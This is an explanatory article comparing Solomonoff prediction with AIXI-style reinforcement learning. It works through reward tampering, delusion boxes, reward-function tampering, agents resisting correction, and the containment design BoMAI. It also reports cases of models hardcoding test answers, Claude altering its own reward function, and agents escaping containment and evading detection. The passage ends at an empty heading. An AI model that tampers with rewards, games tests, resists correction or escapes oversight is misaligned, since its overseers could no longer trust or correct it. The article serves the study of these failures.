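# Does a pure predictor have goals? Solomonoff prediction compared with reinforcement learning

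## What a Solomonoff predictor computes and what AIXI adds to it

A Solomonoff predictor is a mathematical formula that takes the string of bits (zeros and ones) recorded so far and gives a probability for each possible next bit. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous around 1970. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined it with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to collect more of it. He called the resulting ideal agent AIXI.

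No computer can run either formula exactly. Researchers use them as limiting cases for thinking about very capable systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares the theory's relation to working AI with that of thermodynamics to a combustion engine. Thermodynamics is sound physics, but it is not a blueprint for an engine. Researchers have also used the two formulas to argue about safety. AIXI has a goal by construction, since it picks its actions to raise its reward, but people have disagreed since 2008 about whether a powerful predictor would have a goal too.

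### Programs as hypotheses

A computer can store almost any record as bits, so with a fixed encoding, forecasting the weather or the next word of a text reduces to forecasting the next bit. Here $x$ is the string of bits so far, and $xb$ is that string followed by one more bit $b$. At each step the predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1, receives the true bit, and repeats the task with the longer string.

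The hypotheses about where the bits come from are computer programs. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as a laptop can run different software. The Solomonoff predictor needs a particular design of universal machine. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes a machine that reads its program, a string of bits, from a one-way input tape, does its working on a separate tape, and writes results on an output tape that it cannot edit afterwards. The output may stop or go on forever.

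Now put random bits on the input tape, one coin flip at a time. The flips will spell out a given three-bit program with probability 1/8 and a given five-bit program with probability 1/32. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that a machine $U$, fed in this way, prints something that begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of $U$ on $p$ starts with $x$. The sum covers only minimal programs, which would no longer print $x$ without their last bit. Otherwise it would count the same program repeatedly, with different unneeded bits at the end.

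Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so strings with short programs get a high prior. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. The length of the shortest program for a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, and that program alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to the sum.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the preference for simplicity from indifference, so it need not be an extra assumption. If all programs of some large length $\ell$ get the same weight, a three-bit program accounts for exactly one eighth of the total, because any $\ell-3$ bits may follow it without changing what it prints. Shorter programs get more weight because they can be extended to length $\ell$ in more ways.

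To predict, divide:

$$M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

The denominator is the total weight of the programs that fit the data so far, which are those whose output begins with $x$. The numerator is the weight of the programs among these that print $b$ next, so the probability of $b$ is their share of the total weight.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose the string so far is 0101 and only three programs have survived. (The real sum has infinitely many terms.)

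| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit it prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 = 4/32 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 |

The total weight is 6/32. Programs A and C print 0 next and together hold 5/32, so the next bit is 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. If the next bit is 0, the predictor eliminates program B, which printed 1. The remaining 5/32 becomes the new total, of which A holds 4/5 and C holds 1/5. If A and C disagree about a later bit, that bit will eliminate one of them. The predictor learns only by eliminating programs that contradict the data, which increases the remaining programs' shares of the total.

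Suppose a fourth program, D, also of five bits, prints 0101 and then computes forever without printing anything more. Adding it brings the total to 7/32. The next bit is now 0 with probability 5/7 and 1 with probability 1/7, and the remaining 1/7 is assigned to neither. Because of such programs, $M$ is a "semimeasure", whose probabilities may add up to less than one. Solomonoff also described a normalised version, which rescales the probabilities to add up to one and here restores 5/6 and 1/6. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the missing probability has any natural meaning and treats it mainly as a formal consequence of allowing programs that may stop producing output.

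### How good the predictions are

Prediction error is usually measured by log loss. If a predictor gave probability $p$ to the bit that then arrived, its penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A prediction of 1/2 therefore gets a penalty of one bit. In the example, the penalty is about 0.26 bits for a 0 and would have been about 2.58 bits for a 1. A predictor that is certain of the next bit gets no penalty if it is right and an infinite penalty if it is wrong.

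The next-bit probabilities along a string $x$ multiply together to give $M(x)$, so the total log loss on $x$ is at most $-\log_2 M(x)$. Since $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-|p|}$ for any program $p$ that prints $x$, the total loss never exceeds $|p|$, however long the string grows. If program A is the true source in the example, and the weights started out summing to one, the predictor has lost about 2.42 bits on 0101 and 0.26 on the following 0, and it can lose at most another 0.32 on all later bits. Because the total loss is finite over infinitely many steps, the loss per step shrinks towards zero and the probability of the correct bit tends to 1.

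Sterkenburg proves a version of this bound that assumes nothing about the source. On every sequence, the total log loss of a weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of any member by at most the negative logarithm of that member's starting weight.

Many sources are random, and then no predictor can be right every time. The best it can do is match the true probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the true process, for example a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7, and suppose that some program can compute its probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictor converges on them, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the result in this form:

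$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+O(1)$$

The string $x_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ could produce, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. The sum adds up, over all steps, the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability of a 0. It is finite, and the bound on it is smaller for simpler sources. (Rathmanner and Hutter state a bound twice as large because they count the gap for both symbols.) If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347, ignoring the constant. The average squared gap is then at least 0.01, roughly an error of ten percentage points, on fewer than 35,000 of the infinitely many steps.

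The theorem puts a strong bound on the total error but does not limit when the errors occur. A source may behave simply for a long time and then become complicated, so some of the errors may come late. The setting also matters. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls the theory of prediction essentially finished for "non-reactive environments", where forecasts do not affect later bits.

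### Why nobody can run it

Computing $M(x)$ exactly requires knowing which programs print a string that begins with $x$. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others never print, and no general procedure can tell the two apart. One can still approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a running total once its output begins with $x$. This total never decreases, and it approaches $M(x)$ from below.

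The prediction itself is harder to approximate, because it is a ratio of two such totals. Both rise at unknown rates, so the estimate of the ratio can move up and down. It eventually settles, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close it is to the true ratio. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants a forecast today has to stop the computation somewhere. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which no longer has the convergence guarantee for every computable source.

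Such a computable approximation is a *bounded predictor*. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a universal logic of induction, showed that every bounded predictor fails on some computable sequence. In Sterkenburg's simplified version of the argument, we build that sequence one bit at a time, always adding a bit to which the predictor gave probability 1/2 or less. After 0101, the predictor in the example gives probability 5/6 to a 0, so the next bit is a 1.

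This sequence is computable by a program only slightly longer than the predictor's code. Yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every step, which is no better than guessing by coin flip, while a predictor made for this one sequence would lose nothing.

$M$ can learn to predict every computable sequence only because $M$ itself is uncomputable. If its predictions were computable, the sequence that contradicts each of them would be computable too. By the convergence result, $M$ would then learn to predict a sequence that contradicts its every prediction, which is impossible. So no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence.

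Program lengths, and therefore the predictions, also depend on the choice of universal machine $U$, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Suppose that on another universal machine programs A, B and C have 6, 3 and 6 bits. Their weights become 1/64, 8/64 and 1/64, and after the same 0101 the probability of a 0 falls from 5/6 to 1/5. The usual defence is that any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. Sunehag and Hutter explain that the priors of two machines therefore differ by at most a constant factor in either direction, fixed by the lengths of the interpreters, and that the convergence theorem holds for both.

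This guarantee is reassuring about the long run but much less so about the next bit, because the constant can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter ask for a "natural" machine, with no arbitrary complicated strings built into it, but concede that no rigorous definition of natural exists. Sterkenburg adds that, for a given string, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign can be anything at all. A Solomonoff predictor is therefore always defined relative to a choice of $U$.

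### From predicting to acting

AIXI works in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Hutter's illustrations are a limb movement for the action, a camera image for the observation, and for the reward a number that is +1 after a won game of chess, −1 after a lost one and 0 the rest of the time. His rule for choosing the action fits on one line:

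$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-|q|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the Solomonoff prior, except that each program $q$ now takes the agent's actions as input and prints the observations and rewards they would bring about. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final cycle $m$. The alternating sums and maxima work like a chess program's search, which considers a move, the possible replies, and the best move after each reply. The chess program assumes the worst reply, whereas AIXI averages over replies according to their weight.

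| Part of the rule | What it does | Counterpart in the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-\lvert q\rvert}$, summed over programs | weighs the hypotheses that fit the history | the sum over $p$ in $M(x)$ |
| $o_k$ | the observation that comes back | the next bit |
| $a_k$ | the action, which is also an input to every program $q$ | none |
| $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ | the total that ranks one future above another | none |
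| $\max$ and $\arg\max$ | select the action with the best expected total | none |
| $m$ | the planning horizon, the last cycle that counts | none |

A small example shows how much the lower rows matter. Suppose two environment programs have survived, with 4/5 and 1/5 of the weight, and AIXI has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 under either program. The risky action gives 0 under the likelier program and 4 under the other. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 1 for the safe action and 0.8 for the risky one, so AIXI chooses the safe action. With two cycles left, taking the safe action twice gives a total of 2, while starting with the risky action gives an expected total of 2.4. There is a 1/5 chance that the risky action gives 4 and reveals that it will give 4 again, and a 4/5 chance that it gives 0, after which AIXI can still get 1 from the safe action. AIXI therefore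 starts with the risky action, even though the probabilities are the same as before.

As Genewein and colleagues explain, this is why AIXI explores. The rule contains no bonus for novelty, and gathering information is worthwhile exactly when it is expected to lead to more reward later. The Solomonoff predictor has no setting that corresponds to any of this, and its output depends only on the data and the machine $U$.

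*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a shorter definition that separates prediction from reward maximisation. It first forms a mixture environment, a weighted average of all the candidate environments, which gives a probability for each response to each course of action. AIXI is then the policy with the highest expected reward in that mixture. The mixture alone is still a predictor, and it becomes an agent when someone adds a reward and a rule for choosing actions that maximise it.

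AIXI's reward is a number in its input, delivered through a physical or informational path called the reward channel. The rule ranks actions by that number regardless of how it came about. This allows reward tampering, which means raising the number by changing how it is produced or delivered.

Because AIXI acts, it also loses the predictor's best guarantee. Hutter noted in 2003 that no active agent can have loss bounds like those for prediction. AIXI does achieve the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, but that average depends on the prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that under some universal priors AIXI never comes to act optimally. The guarantees differ because a predictor receives the next bit whatever it forecast, while an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes.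 If its prior makes some action look disastrous, the agent may never try it and so never find out whether it is.

Prediction can involve optimisation when someone needs a single guess instead of a probability. The standard rule is to choose the guess with the lowest expected loss. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a test that puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10%. If a missed cancer carries a loss of 1 and a needless treatment a loss of 0.01, the better guess is "cancer", though it is probably false. This minimisation is not part of $M$. An important difference from AIXI's optimisation is that the probability of the next symbol depends on the past and not on the guess, whereas in AIXI's rule the probability of the next observation also depends on the action.

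Three other things are often called predictors and need separate treatment. The first is a bounded predictor, which has limited time and memory, whereas the exact formula assumes no such limits. The second is a trained neural network. Genewein and colleagues regard training a large model to minimise log loss on internet text as a rough, resource-limited approximation of the universal ideal, but training adjusts the network's parameters and does not sum over programs. The third is a prediction-seeking agent, which chooses actions so that its own predictions turn out right. AIXI becomes one if its reward is a score for accuracy. Hutter thought it natural to expect that such an AIXI would predict optimally, but he could report only weak results supporting this. Whatever its reward measures, AIXI still chooses actions to maximise that reward over a horizon.

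### The disputed question

People disagree about whether a powerful predictor must have goals once it is built. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that it must, because an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". The opposite view is that a predictor is a formula that maps data to probabilities and has no goals. A third view is that a predictor will make its forecasts come true if its model of the world includes their effects. Others locate the goals in the hypotheses that a predictor weighs, since a program that fits the data may itself contain an agent with its own aims.

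## Why a reinforcement learner may act on its own reward

AIXI picks the actions that it expects to bring the most total reward. The people who use it want something else, such as a clean floor, and use the reward as a stand-in for it. As long as the reward rises only when the floor gets cleaner, maximising the reward also cleans the floor. But an agent that learns enough about its surroundings may find a way to raise the reward without cleaning the floor.

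### Two explanations of the same reward

Suppose AIXI controls a cleaning robot. After each step an operator types in a score, a computer stores the score in a register (a small piece of memory), and AIXI reads its reward from the register. After a thousand steps, the programs that still fit the history include these two:

- Program T works out how clean the floor is and prints the matching reward.
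- Program R works out what number the register holds and prints that.

The register has held the cleaning score every time, so both programs have output the same thousand rewards. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict the data, and these data contradict neither program. The ratio between their weights therefore stays the same as in the prior, however long the robot goes on cleaning.

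A single typing error would change that. If the operator enters 0.2 for a spotless floor, program T makes a false prediction and is eliminated, while program R remains consistent with the data. A version of T with an exception for that step would also fit, but specifying the step takes extra bits, which lower the program's weight.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, make the same point using the example of a keyboard. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so they expect it to end up with most of the weight. If some course of action would then let AIXI take control of its reward and keep it at the maximum, AIXI would find and follow it. They regard this as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. However, a true hypothesis gains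 weight relative to a false one only when they predict different observations, so the argument also requires the operator to make errors or AIXI to run experiments.

### When tampering pays

Say that cleaning earns 0.9 per step. To tamper, the robot must spend five steps reaching the computer and changing the register. It earns nothing during those steps and 1 per step afterwards. If program R is right, the better plan depends on how many steps remain:

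| Steps left | Total from cleaning | Total from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 15 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 995 |

In general, let the task pay $r$ per step, let tampering take $c$ steps, and let $h$ steps remain. Tampering wins when $h-c>rh$, which rearranges to

$$h>\frac{c}{1-r}$$

Here the break-even point is 5/0.1, or 50 steps. An agent that earned 0.99 per step from the task would need more than 500 steps to come out ahead, and one that already earned the full 1 would never make up the lost reward.

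AIXI may act on the register even if it is unsure that program R is right. Let $w$ be R's share of the weight and let T hold the rest. The robot can spend five steps on the register and then go back to cleaning. If R is right, it earns 1 per step from then on. If T is right, it still earns 0.9 per step and loses only the reward from those five steps. Over 100 steps the expected total is $95w+85.5(1-w)$, which exceeds the 90 it would earn by cleaning throughout once $w$ is above about 0.47. Over 1,000 steps, a share of 5% is enough.

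The threshold falls further if AIXI can first spend one step, without reward, testing whether the reward follows the floor or the register. It can then tamper only if the test shows that the reward follows the register, and its expected total over 100 steps is $94w+89.1(1-w)$. This is greater than 90 when $w$ exceeds about 0.18.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a possible test of this kind. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and an agent receives the number through a camera as its reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. The agent can test which one determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it starts acting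 to maximise the number in the camera's view. It has no natural stopping point, because more energy and stronger defences can always make it a little less likely that an asteroid or a person will disturb the camera. The article concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humans for energy and leave them none to live on.

That conclusion needs much more than the sums above. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the full argument, which rests on six assumptions. The table lists each assumption with a circumstance in which it might fail.

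| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does | A narrow system that can do its job without modelling where the reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly | An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions or stays close to imitating people |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards "reward follows the task" | An agent that has only ever met chess positions, for which a world of chess is far simpler than a world with a computer in it |
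| Testing the two hypotheses costs little | A very short planning horizon, or an agent that has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | Strict physical containment |
| A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win | An agent no more capable than its overseers |

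Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter used two of these weak points, the horizon and containment, to design a variant of AIXI called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI maximises reward only within the current episode. It runs in a sealed room with its operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves, so BoMAI can affect the outside world only after it has received all of the episode's rewards. Given one further formal assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's model of the world eventually reflects this, so it has no incentive to shape events outside the room. Like AIXI, it would need far more computation than anyone could supply.

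Whether the cleaning robot gains by tampering depends on how quickly its room lets it tamper, as well as on the short horizon. With 20 steps left, tampering that takes five steps earns a reward of 15, compared with 18 for not tampering, but a trick that took only one step would earn 19.

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but a bounded agent must plan with a model that contains errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. It also derives a "safe horizon" within which a planner can avoid a relaxed version of the problem. A bounded agent might therefore tamper with its reward when doing so would not increase it, or fail to tamper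 when it would.

### What a predictor does with the same data

Suppose a Solomonoff predictor reads the robot's log, which records every action and reward in bits. Some of its surviving programs contain T and some contain R. While the log shows ordinary cleaning, all of them predict a next reward of 0.9, and so does the predictor. If the log shows the robot changing the register and going back to cleaning, the programs with R predict 1 and those with T predict 0.9, and the predictor divides its probability between the two values according to the programs' weights.

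The predictor's formula contains no sum of rewards over the next 100 steps, so it never compares 90 with 95. A person could use the predictor to estimate each plan's total reward and then decide to tamper, but the person would be making the choice.

### Making accuracy the reward

Hutter described how to give AIXI a prediction problem. AIXI's action is to guess the next bit, and the environment gives it a reward of 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong. AIXI needs no other observation, because a reward of 0 after a guess of 1 means the bit was 0.

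If the agent knows the true probabilities of the sequence, it can maximise total reward over any horizon by maximising the next reward at each step, which means always guessing the likelier bit. The expected total over $m$ steps is $m$ minus the expected number of errors, so a predictor built to make as few errors as possible would make the same guesses. Maximising the next reward also maximises the total because the guesses don't affect the sequence, so the agent can't make later bits easier to predict by planning ahead.

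AIXI is not given the true probabilities or told that its guesses have no effect on the sequence. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input, so some of them describe sequences that depend on its guesses. This weakens the guarantee. If the shortest program for a sequence has $K$ bits, a Solomonoff predictor makes at most about $K$ errors, whereas the best bound Hutter could prove for AIXI is about $2^K$. For a 20-bit program, these bounds are about 20 errors and about a million errors.

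The gap arises because an error by the predictor eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, while Hutter's proof for AIXI guarantees only that an error eliminates one program. That proof covers only a version of AIXI that looks one step ahead. Hutter suspected that a bound proportional to $K$ also holds for AIXI, and he could not construct a sequence on which it did worse.

In Hutter's set-up the agent can only guess. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) also gives agents control over their own inputs, through an imagined "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box, which runs the program on the incoming observation before passing it on. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

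They compared four agents, all based on AIXI, that differ only in what gives them utility and how they weight the future. The paper presents its conclusions as "statements" with supporting "arguments" rather than full proofs.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | the reward number in its observation | sets the number to 1 |
| Goal-seeking agent | observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | fakes the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
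| Prediction-seeking agent | correct predictions of its next observation | produces a stream that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | observations that rule out as many environments as possible | does not use it consistently |

They calculate when the reinforcement learner will start using the box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it would expect without using one. Its expected reward is at least $P$ if it uses the box and at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$ if it doesn't, where the upper bound assumes a full reward in every world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For the cleaning robot, whose $\bar r$ is 0.9, this threshold is about 91%.

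The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence, because each step of delay halves its utility. If reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps and faking it takes three observations, the agent does better by faking it whenever the probability that this works is above 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent matters most here because it can contain a Solomonoff predictor. The predictor outputs the most probable next observation, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if that observation arrives. The agent chooses actions to maximise the number of correct predictions over its horizon.

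Ring and Orseau count prediction errors to show why this leads the agent to use the box. A predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho$ errors in learning an environment with prior probability $\rho$. Suppose that the true environment has a prior of $2^{-1000}$, while all the environments that contain a box have a combined prior of $2^{-50}$. The agent would then make about 1,000 errors in learning everything about the true environment, but only about 50 in learning that a box exists. After that, further observations of the world may cause more errors, whereas an endless row of zeros from the box will cause none, so the agent programs the box to show it zeros instead of the world.

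The same predictor on its own would keep reading the difficult environment and making errors until it had learned that environment, because it cannot exchange a hard sequence for an easy one. We measure the predictor's accuracy from outside, whereas the agent uses its accuracy to rank its actions. Adding that ranking is enough to produce tampering, even though the reward measures only correct prediction.

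Unlike the reinforcement learner, the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. It gains most from observations it failed to predict, and it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

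The agents that use the box also differ in how much of the world they still perceive. The reinforcement learner can fake its reward alone and still receive its real observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer perceive the world.

This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only alternative to the reinforcement learner's program is one that always collects zero reward. In this case, the best reinforcement learner with a box behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to keep its code intact. The prediction-seeking agent also comes to resemble this survival agent, but it needs information about threats to its code, which the box hides.

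### Changing the score and changing the evidence

The delusion box alters the evidence that determines a reward, whereas changing the register alters the score directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate problems and analyses both with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can influence what.

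An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. On a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision through the event to a reward. Such a path shows only that the goal is possible, because each arrow stands for a possible influence that might turn out to be zero.

Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds only.

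In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns states into rewards. Two squares on the grid hold the rewards for a diamond and a rock, and stepping on a square switches its value between −1 and +1. The rule at first rewards rocks by mistake, and visiting the user corrects it. A standard reinforcement learner gets the most reward by setting both values to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

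In *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function), the agent leaves the rule unchanged but alters its input. Here the rule's input covers only four squares near the agent, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area.

Neither outcome is inevitable for every reward maximiser. Everitt and colleagues discuss a design in which the agent judges every future by its current reward function. If the cleaning robot worked this way, and its current function scored the floor itself, it would value 100 steps of cleaning at 90. It would value tampering and then returning to cleaning at only 85.5, because changing the register would add nothing to the score.

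An agent with this design has a reason to protect its old reward function if it foresees how a new one would change its later actions. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that plans as if its reward function will never change does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. AIXI uses neither design, since it reads its reward from its input and maximises the number it expects to read.

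An agent can also collect unintended reward without tampering, by bringing about a state of the world for which the rule gives too much reward. Everitt and colleagues count this as gaming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had earlier used "reward hacking" for both behaviours. Its examples include agents that win video games by exploiting glitches and an imagined board-game player that tampers with the sensor counting its score. The difference matters for evidence about trained models, because a model that passes a badly written test by supplying memorised answers has exploited the grader without altering the test or the path by which the score reaches the model.

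### Whether training produces a reward-seeker

AIXI compares every possible course of action, including those it has never tried. Most trained networks do not, and Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the usual conclusions about reward-seeking therefore do not carry over to them. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly and give it no separate model of the world to plan with. In the simplest of these methods, called REINFORCE, the update after an action $a$ in situation $s$ is

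$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability it gives to the action, $R$ is the reward that followed and $\alpha$ is a small step size. A high reward makes the same action more likely in similar situations. The reward only scales the update, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it in any way.

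If this method had trained the cleaning robot, a thousand rewarded steps would have strengthened whatever computations lead to cleaning. The robot has never changed the register, so no reward has strengthened that behaviour. A plan that would bring a total reward of 95 does not influence a network that has never tried the plan and does not calculate totals.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. Training selects for high reward, and people often argue from this that we should expect such agents. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic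 fitness but did not produce animals that aim for it.

Turner adds that a capable agent that has come to value tidy rooms would have a reason not to press a reward button. Pressing it would reinforce pressing, and the agent would later stop tidying rooms. Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges to the reward-maximising policy, but Turner objects that their conditions do not hold in practice. For example, they require the agent to try every action, and a robot that did so even once would soon destroy itself.

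Turner accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as its limit.

The argument is much weaker for systems that plan. If a program searches through possible futures and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, it compares 90 with 95 even if it has never tampered before. Turner thought his main lessons also applied to systems with a model of the world, but expected the set-up to make a substantial difference.

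Agents that must master unfamiliar tasks are another difficult case. Such an agent might have fifty attempts at each of many new video games and learn what counts as success only from the score. To do well, it has to try things, work out what raises the score and then do those things. Any system that succeeds across many games must in some way model where its score comes from. Training can therefore produce deliberate pursuit of a score, which makes tampering more plausible. It does not settle what such an agent would do when raising the score conflicts with the game's evident purpose, and Turner's definition depends on that choice.

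Some of the dispute comes from using one word for two processes. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between learning from feedback and choosing actions. An agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while an agent that keeps learning, as people do, does both. The training algorithm adjusts the network towards higher reward, but the update formula does not show whether the resulting network chooses its actions for the sake of reward.

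In a later essay on his site, TurnTrout, Turner writes that he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He says he had overlooked how much language models learn before reinforcement learning begins. They have already learned from text what a reward is, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning about reward that they produce. They may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward.

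He also says he would be proved wrong if someone published a system that, after standard training, chooses reward over task completion in more than 70% of clear choices across varied tasks, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio writes that a trained system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, although the rewards only served to adjust the network. He offers this as a description of behaviour, and he predicts more serious misbehaviour as models get better at finding actions that achieve their goals. Turner's follow-up criticises Bengio for treating reward maximisation as a matter of definition. Both accept that reward works by changing the network, but they disagree about what the changed network will do in situations its training did not cover.

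Turner says that a similar lesson holds for loss signals. If he is right, training a network to predict by reducing its log loss does not by itself give it the goal of low log loss.

### What trained models have done

Language models exploit flawed graders, and Alex Turner reports that this happens often in leading models. In a typical case, a model that should write a working function instead hardcodes the answers that the automatic tests check for. Turner says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, cut more corners than any other deployed model he had used. He classes all of this as specification gaming, because the models don't change the scoring process.

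In an Anthropic experiment called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000, and he takes this low rate as support for his prediction. The experiment did not measure how often a model chose its actions for the sake of reward without altering the reward function, and Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for that. Even a model that writes in its reasoning about getting a higher reward may only mean doing the task well.

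In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was one of the incidents from around that time that Bengio set out to explain. He describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

The kind of cheating Bengio describes could take either form. An agent that read the grading code could use it to exploit the grader. An agent that changed the evaluation's settings would interfere with the process that produces the score, which is much closer to tampering.

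An evaluation usually measures a model without training it, so a better score would have brought these agents no reward. Their behavior fits Bengio's description of systems that act as if rewards were still coming, but it does not meet Turner's standard. Nobody gave the agents a clear choice between a higher score and a completed task, and agents whose goal was to pass the test might have behaved the same way.

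The incident also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. Bengio explains that models of this kind first learn to imitate human text and then go through reinforcement learning. He suspects both stages. He includes imitation because the people who wrote the text were pursuing their own goals.

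## The view that a predictor needs goals to decide what to compute

The Solomonoff formula sums over every program that fits the data, so it involves no choice among them. A bounded predictor can run only a limited number of steps before its next forecast is due, so it must choose which programs to run and skip almost all the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, thought that in a very capable system, whatever makes this choice would amount to a goal.

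### The argument

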